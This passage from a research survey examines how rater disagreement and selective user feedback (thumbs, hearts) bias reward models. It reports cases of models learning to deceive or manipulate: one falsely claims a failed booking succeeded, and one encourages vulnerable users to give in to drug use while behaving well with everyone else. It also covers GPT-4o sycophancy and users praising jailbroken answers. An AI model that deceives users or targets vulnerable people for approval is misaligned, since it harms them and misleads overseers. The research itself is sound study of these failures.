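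A harder problem for both tie models is that people call ties more readily on some questions than on others. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets of votes between chatbots and found that the difficulty and subjectivity of a question predicted draws better than how evenly matched the two models were. Rating systems predicted the outcomes of battles better, by a relative 1–3%, when their updates ignored draws. This finding concerns a model's overall rating, and a draw can be weak evidence about that while still being informative about two particular answers. But it does count against using one threshold for every prompt. Suppose the true difference between two answers is 1 and the threshold on some topic is 2, so that 68% of raters call a tie. A Rao–Kupper model with its threshold fixed at 1 would estimate the difference as about 0.49, because it would treat the extra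 ties as evidence that the answers are close.

A tie can also hide two opposite judgments, since one picture may follow the instructions better while the other looks better. *EditReward* (2025), a paper on image editing, turns each such tie into two training examples with opposite winners. In a plain Bradley–Terry loss the two examples would cancel, just as half-wins do, so the extra information is kept only if the reward model scores the two qualities separately.

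### What raters disagree about

Developers lose little by filtering out disagreement if it is mostly error. Zhang and colleagues checked whether it is, using HelpSteer2 with the disputed samples restored and MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four raters each. They called a pair *diverging* if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

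The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
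| Errors in an answer that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

The samples were small and the coding took judgment, so the percentages are rough. Still, errors in the answers played a part in no more than a quarter of the cases. A developer who filtered MultiPref for agreement would lose many of its comparisons about length and many about how to refuse, where a company might most want to know what people think.

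Zhang and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on MultiPref's majority labels. The model gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed on a preference, and 66% even when most raters had called a tie. Its confidence was about as high on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every individual vote lowered these averages to 67% and 58%, but the model's confidence still did not distinguish diverging pairs from the rest.

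A single score per answer cannot distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones. If half the raters love $a$ and half love $b$, the best score difference is zero, the same as if nobody cared. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the reward model predict a mean and a variance for each answer. They counted a difference of less than 0.5 between draws from the two answers' distributions as a tie and one above 1.5 as a strong preference, and fitted the model to the full distribution of votes. To test whether it could identify divided pairs, they measured how often it ranked a diverging pair as more divisive than an agreed one, where guessing gives 50%. On MultiPref, the new model scored 62%, while the Bradley–Terry models scored 46% with majority labels and 44% with all votes. The new model also predicted which answer people preferred as well as the Bradley–Terry models did. However, 62% is far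 from reliable, and nobody can train such a model once the minority votes are gone.

A developer who records who each rater is can also look for patterns in the disagreement. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings of how harmful prompts are, together with the raters' traits. Predictions tailored to the rater were significantly more accurate than predictions of a consensus, so at least some of the disagreement was predictable and can't have been carelessness. The raters were all in the United States and judged English prompts instead of models' answers.

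### Opinions that people form when asked

Some votes may not express a prior opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same question months apart, gave close to random answers. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People with no view give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later work on *constructed preferences* found that people often form a judgment on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

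Ghafouri, Choi, Dey and Ferrara apply these ideas to feedback data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They first searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of their own chats with language models, for cases where one person had rated an identical exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They found 44. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for inconsistency, so the counts do not measure how common either type is.

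Next they took seven pairs of similar prompts from PluriHarms, which 100 people had rated for harm. Three of the pairs made the same request in different words, and a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater scored a request to override a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

Researchers used the PluriHarms prompts to test what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with a random set of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. They then drew five raters at a time, took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, and compared the results with votes drawn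 from all raters. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

The 13-point gap is between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The paper's appendix counts 17 prompts whose labels change when only the consistent half votes and 11 whose labels change when only the inconsistent half does. If PluriHarms has 150 prompts, the 18.6% flip rate matches the two counts added together, and removing inconsistent raters flips about 11%. Some labels would also flip if a developer removed a random half of the raters, particularly on prompts with average scores near the cut-off of 50.

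The measure of inconsistency is the larger problem because it doesn't use repeated items. A rater might give 95 to a request for ways to win a child's trust online and 5 to a parent's question about warning signs. Both prompts belong to a theme about harm to children, so this rater's scores vary a lot within the theme, while the scores of someone who gives every prompt in it 90 don't vary at all. A filter based on this measure could remove people who judge case by case and keep those who judge by topic.

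Even so, the result is useful to anyone planning to filter out inconsistent raters. Those raters are more permissive on average, so removing them changes the verdicts as well as the noise. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so comparing the raters' backgrounds before and after filtering might not reveal the change. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

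### Careless or outvoted

Some feedback is bad. In PRISM, one person gave 91 to an answer that repeated the user's message word for word. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, make the general case for cleaning feedback data. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the score differences for each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favoured the answer the rater had rejected. A reward model trained only on the fifth of the data where the average most strongly favoured the rejected answer did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and it improved considerably when the researchers flipped those labels.

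This is strong evidence that the labels were unusual, but weaker evidence that they were wrong. Ten models trained on the same votes will mostly learn the majority's preferences, so they will disagree with a sincere minority vote just as they would with a mistake. The test doesn't separate the two either. GPT-4 had cleaned the validation labels, and flipping minority votes would raise accuracy on any test set that reflects the majority.

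Agreement rates have the same ambiguity. Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite a rate of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. Two raters will agree about 73% of the time if everyone shares one opinion on every pair and each person independently gets 16% of the labels wrong. They will agree equally often if nobody makes a mistake and opinion on every pair splits 84 to 16. Removing the dissenting labels would be right in the first case, but in the second it would discard the opinions of about a sixth of the raters on each pair.

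Three inexpensive checks can distinguish these cases. The first is to show raters some items twice. In the example, a rater who makes random errors repeats the earlier verdict only 73% of the time, while a rater with a settled minority view always repeats it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15–20 repeats per rater. They estimate that repeating 5% would cost $250 on a $5,000 project. This many repeats is enough to estimate how noisy the whole dataset is, but not to judge individual raters, because with 20 repeats a rate of 73% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

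Developers can also mix in items whose correct rating is known, such as a response that just repeats the prompt. These help distinguish careless raters, who will get some wrong, from raters with unusual tastes, who should not. Developers have to choose these items because they have a right answer, not because past raters agreed on them. Otherwise the check again tests whether raters hold the majority view. Polite refusals are a bad choice because MultiPref raters often disagreed about refusals.

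Finally, the developer can compare agreement within and between groups of raters. If errors cause the disagreement, two raters from the same group will agree no more often than two from different groups. If the 84–16 split follows a recorded trait such as profession, agreement will be perfect within each group and zero between them. Real data will fall between these extremes, and if agreement is the same within and between groups, the developer may just have recorded the wrong trait.

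| Possible cause | Repeated items | Known-answer items | Agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Verdicts change on all kinds of items | Many misses | No higher than between groups |
| Hard or close item | Most raters change their verdicts on that item | Few misses | No higher than between groups |
| No settled opinion | Verdicts change on some topics | Few misses | No higher than between groups |
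| Minority view | Verdicts stay the same | Few misses | Higher, if the trait is recorded |
| Different reading of the instructions | Verdicts stay the same | Few misses | Higher, if the group shares the reading |

The last two rows can look identical in the data. A rater who misreads "helpful" as "comforting" will be as consistent as one who understood the instructions but values comfort more than others do. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they apply the criteria, which would show whether the developer should keep the votes or rewrite the instructions.

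## Who clicks thumbs and hearts, and what models learn from it

Paid raters are assigned a list of tasks, so any task they skip shows up as a gap. Chatbot users have no such list, so what a developer can learn from their ratings depends on who bothers to click and why.

### How often people give feedback, and in which direction

Meta reports that about 0.1% of messages get a heart, but first-hand rates like this are hard to find. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated with a thumb. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,000 rated conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. These samples include only rated conversations, so they don't show how rare ratings are.

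Self-reported rates are very different. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. Of these, 76% said they had clicked a thumb at some point, and 53% of that group said they did so in at least about half of their sessions. Part of the difference arises because these answers are about sessions, and one session can contain many messages. But the researchers also recruited on forums for keen ChatGPT users and screened some participants by whether they had given feedback, so the results can't be generalized to all users.

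People also judge an answer in their next message. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied these follow-ups in WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. They had a language model sort 10,000 follow-ups and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a sample they read themselves, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

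Seventeen complaints for every word of praise could mean that the answers were bad or that satisfied users rarely say so. If 80% of the answers satisfied their users, then 1.25% of satisfied users gave praise and 85% of dissatisfied users complained, so dissatisfied users were $k = 68$ times as likely to give feedback. If only half the answers were satisfactory, $k$ would be 17. Dissatisfied users have more reason to respond, because a complaint may get them a better answer and thanks won't. Users who have what they need may also leave without replying, so the last answer in a conversation has no follow-up to classify.

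The rate also depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. They counted rephrasing a request or asking for a missing detail as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues told their classifier to label a message neutral unless it contained strong, explicit evidence. Both teams found that praise was rare.

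### Which users and which subjects

In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely than others to have clicked a thumb. They may not click more readily, since they have probably read more answers and so had more chances to click. Either way, daily users can contribute far more ratings to the training data. If a daily user reads 100 answers a month and rates 2%, while an occasional user reads 5 and rates 1%, the daily user supplies 40 times as many ratings. If both rated the same percentage, the daily user would still supply 20 times as many.

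That concentration makes the feedback less useful for training reward models. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on two series of datasets matched in size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The models trained on more users consistently scored better on a standard benchmark. A developer with plenty of feedback could therefore improve its reward model by using fewer ratings from each person.

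Some users never rate anything because they don't know they can, so their feedback propensity is zero whatever they think of the answers. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, this was the most common reason among the 78 people who hadn't used any of ChatGPT's three feedback features, given by 35% of them. More than three-quarters of the survey's respondents were under 35, so the share could be quite different among users today.

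Feedback also varies with what people use the assistant for. Han and colleagues report that hearts at Meta cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to end a conversation warmly. On Bing Copilot, thumbs were least likely to be positive for activities such as generating images and analysing data.

Tomlinson and colleagues compared those shares with a language model's estimate of how often Copilot had completed the user's task. Across work activities, the correlation was above 0.75, which is decent evidence that thumbs carry information about which activities go well. But the correlation would be much the same if dissatisfied users were five times more likely to click than satisfied ones in every activity, and it doesn't compare two answers to the same prompt. The researchers were wary of selection bias and based most of their analysis on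 a separate random sample of conversations.

Users also praise a model for purposes other than judging its answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts preceding praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts or those preceding complaints. When they read the prompts, they found users praising the model for not refusing an improper request. In the Chatbot Arena data, many users were trying to get a model to ignore its safety training and used praise to encourage it to go further. A developer who trains on that praise rewards the model for complying, even if the user thought the answer was poor.

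The toxicity comparison relies on automatic labels. The classifier that found the praise had to choose between positive, negative and no feedback, and it got only 55% of labels right when Liu, Zhang and Choi tested it on their fully annotated conversations. If its mistakes were unrelated to toxicity, they would have made the difference look smaller than it is.

### What Meta's reward model learned from hearts

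Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million answers, of which 100,000 had a heart. Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 111. The factor is the same for every answer, as in King and Zeng's sample of wars, so it doesn't change how the answers rank. Answers that satisfied users but received no heart still count as 0.

The yes/no format alone did little harm. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking winners than one trained on the pairs. But every answer in that experiment had a label, so the result doesn't show what happens when most labels are missing.

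On held-out conversations, the heart model scored an answer with a heart above one without 85% of the time. The two answers usually came from different conversations, so some of this accuracy could come from recognising friendly chats. The model often gave its highest scores to affectionate farewells, and it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also penalised valid refusals, because people rarely give them hearts. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly. The researchers kept the data and used a separate safety reward model to counteract the bias.

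They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 on the safety reward model, and differed only in the weight on hearts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts with real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
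| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The heart figures come from a live test that randomly assigned users to a version. With a million prompts per version, the baseline's 0.1% rate is about 1,000 hearts, compared with 1,097 and 1,280 for the other two versions. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

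Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which has no fixed zero. The differences in score, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. If the scores are in log-odds, raters would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 52% and 56% of the time. That loss is modest but real for a model whose main purpose is to help.

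In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the aggressive version learned to use the word four times as often as the baseline. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Yet the farewells can explain little of the 28% gain. Even if every added "bye" drew twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such answers from 0.72% to 2.8% would lift the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from tone. The answers stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users may have liked the cheerful answers better, or cheerful answers may make people more likely to click. The heart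 rate is quality times the propensity to click, so the test can't separate the two effects.

### Why predicting hearts is not the same as predicting quality

Han and colleagues also used the reward model to predict how new versions of the chatbot would perform. They took ten versions that hadn't been trained on hearts, scored their answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the change in how often real users gave hearts when they tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. Even allowing for the small number of versions, the true correlation is probably at least 0.8.

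This is strong evidence that the model predicts hearts, but it isn't evidence about quality. Suppose two versions each satisfy 80% of users, but 10 in 10,000 satisfied users leave a heart with the first and 13 in 10,000 do with the second, which is warmer. The heart rate rises from 0.080% to 0.104%, a gain of 30%, and an accurate predictor of hearts would forecast that gain. Ten versions that differed only in warmth could produce a correlation close to 1 even if none was better than another.

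Random assignment makes the users of each version alike on average, so the difference in hearts is an effect of the version. It doesn't solve the problem, though, because a version can have that effect by changing how readily people click.

The heart model's average scores for the two versions trained on hearts were 18% and 33% above the baseline's, and both figures lie within the margins of error of the gains in the live test. Its forecasts of hearts were therefore reasonably accurate in the same experiment in which helpfulness fell and goodbyes became more common.

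Some separate evidence suggests that hearts reflect satisfaction. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. However, people who like a product may both click more and come back more, regardless of the quality of a particular answer, and a 10-point difference is very large when only 0.1% of messages get a heart. Han and colleagues recommend checking helpfulness, factuality and safety alongside the heart score, which on its own would give too much weight to a positive tone.

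### Complaints about refusals

Peng and colleagues treated silence differently from Meta. They sorted WildChat follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction and, after some corrections, dropped the neutral ones, which left 186,000 answers. This avoids counting a contented user who changes the subject as dissatisfied, but it doesn't remove the imbalance between complaints and praise.

To get more positive examples, the researchers counted interested follow-up questions as mild approval. They also relabelled 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised an answer on the same topic within two turns. These additions enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies a final size of about 55,000 answers, or 29% of the dataset. In the first sample of 10,000, only 6% of non-neutral messages were positive.

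Not all of those labels record what a user thought, because the researchers' instructions allowed the labelling model to judge the answer when a message was unclear, marking a good answer as positive and a bad one as rejected. The reward model did about as well on several benchmarks as models trained on large sets of human comparisons. That result reflects the whole procedure, including the labelling model's judgements, so it doesn't show how much users' feedback could achieve alone.

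Users often complained when a model had rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the dataset. This correction had a far larger effect than its size would suggest. They retrained their smaller, 4-billion-parameter reward model without this correction, without the 12,310 added positives, and without either. They then tested each reward model by having it choose between a refusal and a helpful answer.

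| Training data | Harmful request: chose the refusal | Harmless request: chose the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the added positives | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without the refusal correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the refusal correction, the reward model preferred the helpful answer for nearly all harmless requests and most harmful ones. With the correction, it was much better at supporting justified refusals, but it also favoured refusing more than a quarter of the harmless requests. Average accuracy across the two tests rose from 63% to 81%, so the model did get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who looked only at the harmful requests would miss the 25-point drop in accuracy on the harmless ones.

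A few hundred labels can matter this much because almost nothing else in the data covers the same situation. In Liu, Zhang and Choi's sample, fewer than 1% of WildChat answers were refusals, and refusals were about as common before praise as before complaints. Complaints about refusals are therefore a small share of all complaints, but they may make up most of a reward model's training data on refusals.

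Dropping the neutral messages probably makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 users make harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If 300 complain and 700 accept the refusal and ask about something else, the dataset keeps 300 refusals, all with a negative label. Correcting those labels helps, but the 700 users who accepted the refusal are still missing. Even if the complaints are sincere, they appear after every refusal in the dataset, although only 30% of users complained.

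### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The thumbs signal was one of several changes in the update, along with better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

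OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and so probably amplified the shift. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post separates the effect of the thumbs from the effects of the other changes.

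Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. In Meta's experiment, the weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7, but helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose, because training could move the model only so far from its starting point. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o, but OpenAI does not give the reward weights needed to check.

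Another possible explanation is that users who enjoyed being agreed with clicked thumbs-up, while those who found it grating left without clicking. OpenAI didn't test this or discuss in its posts which users click. Most users may instead have sincerely liked the agreeable answers, in which case thumbs from everyone would have pushed the model in the same direction.

Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results seemed favourable. If selective clicking had distorted the training signal, it would have distorted the thumbs in the test in the same way, so the thumbs could not show whether this had happened. Side-by-side preferences and usage are less exposed to this distortion, so the favourable results give some support to the idea that people liked the model, at least for a short time. Some expert testers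 had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

### Selective clicking and sincere approval

The two explanations call for different remedies. If every user rated every answer, a problem caused by selective clicking would disappear, but if people sincerely approve of a bad answer, the complete feedback would contain the same mistake with less noise.

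Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied sincere approval using language models as simulated users. They repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from its conversations with these users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. A user who believes the booking succeeded is likely to click thumbs-up, so collecting more ratings from such users would reinforce the false claim.

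In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from background information about each user. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the second group, it encouraged them and behaved properly with everyone else.

Reweighting would do little about this. If the vulnerable 2% clicked ten times as readily as other users, they would supply 17% of the feedback, and a developer could scale that back to 2%. But the language model can distinguish these users from the rest, so the majority's ratings have little bearing on how it treats them. In the earlier example of people who want short or long answers, reweighting restores the majority's choice because the reward model can't distinguish the groups.

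Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, and claim only that it is plausible for some minorities of users. They also tried adding safety training and using a language model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Sharma and colleagues looked for something similar in real conversations with Claude. They used a language model to identify conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. They call this "disempowerment potential". Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up for all three types, consistently across subjects.

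Selective clicking could produce this result on its own. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied in both kinds of conversation. With $k=5$ in ordinary conversations, 44% of thumbs are positive. If people who have confided in the chatbot are more reluctant to give it a thumbs-down, so that $k$ is only 2, the share rises to 67%. Sharma and colleagues had ratings only from people who chose to rate, and they warn that the rated conversations differ from Claude's general traffic.

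One of their findings does point to sincere approval. The share of thumbs-up was also above average where users showed signs of adopting a false belief. These users had written things like "you've opened my eyes", and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Their messages are evidence of approval apart from the thumb, so they would presumably still have approved if everyone had rated.

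Thumbs-up ratings were much less common where people had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. This finding is partly circular, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the regret that users expressed. It still suggests that the timing of a rating matters, since a user might give the draft a thumbs-up on reading it and a thumbs-down after seeing how the recipient reacts. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who regrets sending the message may also never return to the conversation. The developer could then have every user's first impression but lack the later judgment, which is missing because it would have been negative.

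Changes in who gives feedback also make trends hard to interpret. Between late 2024 and late 2025, signs of disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including that better models give people fewer ordinary failures to complain about. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 600 are complaints about basic errors. If the complaints fall by half, the disempowering share rises from 4% to 5.7%, even though there are still 40 such conversations.

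The researchers also checked whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, gave higher scores to disempowering ones. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to invite such answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering answers stayed about the same as the groups grew. So the reward model did not favour these answers, as users' thumbs ratings did, but it did not discourage them either.

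## Testing whether gaps are informative and bounding their effect

Selective clicking and sincere approval can produce the same log. Collecting more clicks of the same kind doesn't help to tell them apart, and neither does using a model that fits the clicks better. A developer can still rule out some explanations and work out how unequal the click rates would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

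### Two explanations for the same clicks

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations and users rate 20 of them, giving 8 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down. These counts fit 40% of users being satisfied if everyone is equally likely to rate, but they also fit 80% being satisfied if dissatisfied users are six times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

| | Equal click rates | Unequal click rates |
|---|---|---|
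| Satisfied users | 400 | 800 |
| Share of them who click | 2% | 1% |
| **Thumbs-up** | **8** | **8** |
| Dissatisfied users | 600 | 200 |
| Share of them who click | 2% | 6% |
| **Thumbs-down** | **12** | **12** |
| **No click** | **980** | **980** |

The log contains only the rows in bold, and they are identical. Morandi and Viswanathan describe the problem as two equations in three unknowns. If $q$ is the share of satisfied users, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

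$$q\,r_1=0.008,\qquad (1-q)\,r_0=0.012.$$

For any $q$ from 0.8% to 98.8%, some pair of click rates satisfies both equations. Collecting a million conversations would give more precise values for the right-hand sides, but it would not add a third equation, so it would not determine $q$.

Testing models' predictions on held-out clicks doesn't help much in choosing between assumptions about click rates. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated thumbs ratings for a dataset in which 62.5% of the answers were good. A model that assumed equal click rates within each topic estimated that 36% were good. One that allowed unequal rates, with prior assumptions about their size, estimated 55%. The two models predicted held-out counts about equally well.

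Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that any model in which feedback is missing not at random has a counterpart in which it is missing at random. The two fit the observed data equally well. The counterpart keeps everything the fitted model implies about the recorded data, including how much is missing, and replaces only what the model implies about the missing values. In the example, the unequal-rates model implies that 792 of the 980 silent users were satisfied. Its counterpart implies the same clicks but gives the silent users the clickers' 40% satisfaction rate, which makes 392 satisfied.

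A statistical test can reject "missing at random" only within an assumed family of models. For example, a developer might assume that satisfaction rises smoothly with answer length, fit a model, and find that whether users click to give feedback depends significantly on their satisfaction. If the true relationship between length and satisfaction has a different shape, the test may have rejected only because the assumed curve was wrong.

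Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of about 2,000 people, taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence in December 1990. Some people answered "don't know" when asked whether they favoured independence or would vote. Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates of the yes vote from 74.1% to 89.2%, and four of them reproduced the observed data perfectly. The missing-at-random counterparts of those four all gave 89.2%, and the actual result was 88.5%. Missing at random was a good assumption here, but this was known only after the plebiscite. The example only weakly supports making the same assumption about thumbs ratings, because most people in the survey answered the questions, while 98% of the chatbot's users did not click.

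### Checks that still help

If feedback is missing completely at random, the feedback rate is the same everywhere, apart from sampling noise. A developer can check this by comparing rates across topics, languages, answer lengths and model versions. If users rate 4% of coding conversations and 1% of cooking conversations, with thousands of each, the gaps are not completely random. Equal rates, however, don't establish that the gaps are random. If coding users behave like those in the left-hand column of the table and cooking users like those in the right-hand one, both topics have a 2% feedback rate and 40% positive ratings, even though satisfaction differs by 40 points.

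Sharma and colleagues classified both rated Claude conversations and 1.5 million randomly chosen ones. A developer who has a random sample from the same period as the ratings can divide a conversation type's share of the rated data by its share of the sample. A ratio of 2 means users rate that type twice as often as average. The ratio doesn't show whether the extra ratings come from satisfied or dissatisfied users.

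Comparing model versions allows a sharper test. If satisfied and dissatisfied users each click at the same rates as before, a rise in satisfaction produces more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down. Suppose an update moves thumbs-up from 0.8% to 1.5% of conversations and thumbs-down from 1.2% to 1.5%. The positive share of ratings rises from 40% to 50%, but a change in satisfaction alone cannot make both kinds of click more common. At least one group's click rate must have changed, so the developer shouldn't assume the update made users happier.

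The results also depend on whether the developer counts answers or conversations. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, but in 2% of conversations. Conversations with a negative tone averaged about 10 turns, compared with 4 for neutral ones. If each turn had an independent 0.6% chance of being rated, 5.8% of ten-turn conversations would contain a rating, compared with 2.4% of four-turn conversations. Negative conversations would then be overrepresented among rated ones, even if unhappy users were no more likely to rate any given turn.

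Nam and colleagues also found that thumbs ratings tended to match the sentiment of users' messages. This is some evidence that the clicks were sincere, but only 32 turns had both a thumb and a clearly positive or negative message. We cannot use this comparison to test whether gaps are informative, because all 32 turns had a click.

Average ratings can also vary with length and speed. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports that messages rated 4 or 5 averaged 2,123 characters, while those rated 1 or 2 averaged 1,275. The average rating was 4.25 when the assistant took less than 10 seconds and 3.98 when it took more than 30. Users may prefer long, fast answers, or an answer's length and speed may affect who rates it. A developer should look at the share of messages rated in each length or speed band as well as the average rating. If the average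 rises while the share stays flat, satisfied and dissatisfied users may be equally likely to rate, or their click rates may have changed in ways that cancel out.

In a small deployment, the developer can check coverage for each person. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) does this for 11 users whom the researchers had asked for feedback on each completed analysis. They submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations, and each user's ratio of feedback to conversations fell between 67% and 100%. The researchers treated these ratios as lower bounds because some conversations may not have called for feedback. With 86% coverage, the missing judgments can shift a yes/no average by at most 14 percentage points.

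If the developer sends reminders, it can compare people who rate early with those who rate late. Suppose 60% of those who reply at once are satisfied, 70% of those who need one reminder, and 78% of those who need two. Satisfaction then rises with the number of reminders needed, and people who never reply may be even more satisfied. Extending the trend to them is a guess, because they may differ from people who reply late. For the same reason, a flat trend doesn't rule out informative gaps.

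When paid raters work under a time limit, their response times can show whether the limit removes more votes for one answer than for the other. If 15% of the votes for answer $a$ arrive in the last minute, compared with 2% of the votes for $b$, the limit probably cut off more votes for $a$. If votes for both answers arrive well before the limit, the limit is unlikely to be the problem, but raters may still be skipping comparisons selectively.

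Morandi and Viswanathan suggest dividing conversations into narrower topics and recalculating overall satisfaction. If the estimate changes noticeably, the broader topics probably hid differences in who gives feedback. A stable estimate is less informative, because unhappy users might be more likely to give feedback in every topic, however narrow.

These checks don't show what the silent users thought. Finding out requires surveying a random sample of users. Suppose 40% of thumbs are positive, but 100 randomly chosen users all reply to a follow-up survey and 78 are satisfied. The 95% confidence interval for satisfaction is roughly 69% to 85%, which excludes 40%. Ignoring sampling noise in the thumbs, this puts $k$, the ratio of dissatisfied users' feedback rate to satisfied users' feedback rate, between about 3.3 and 8.5.

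### Worst-case bounds

Without a follow-up survey, the developer can still calculate how far off the estimate might be. As Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain, nonresponse usually rules out a single estimate unless the analyst makes untestable assumptions, but it doesn't rule out bounds. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from the identity

$$P(Y=1)=P(Y=1\mid R=1)P(R=1)+P(Y=1\mid R=0)P(R=0).$$

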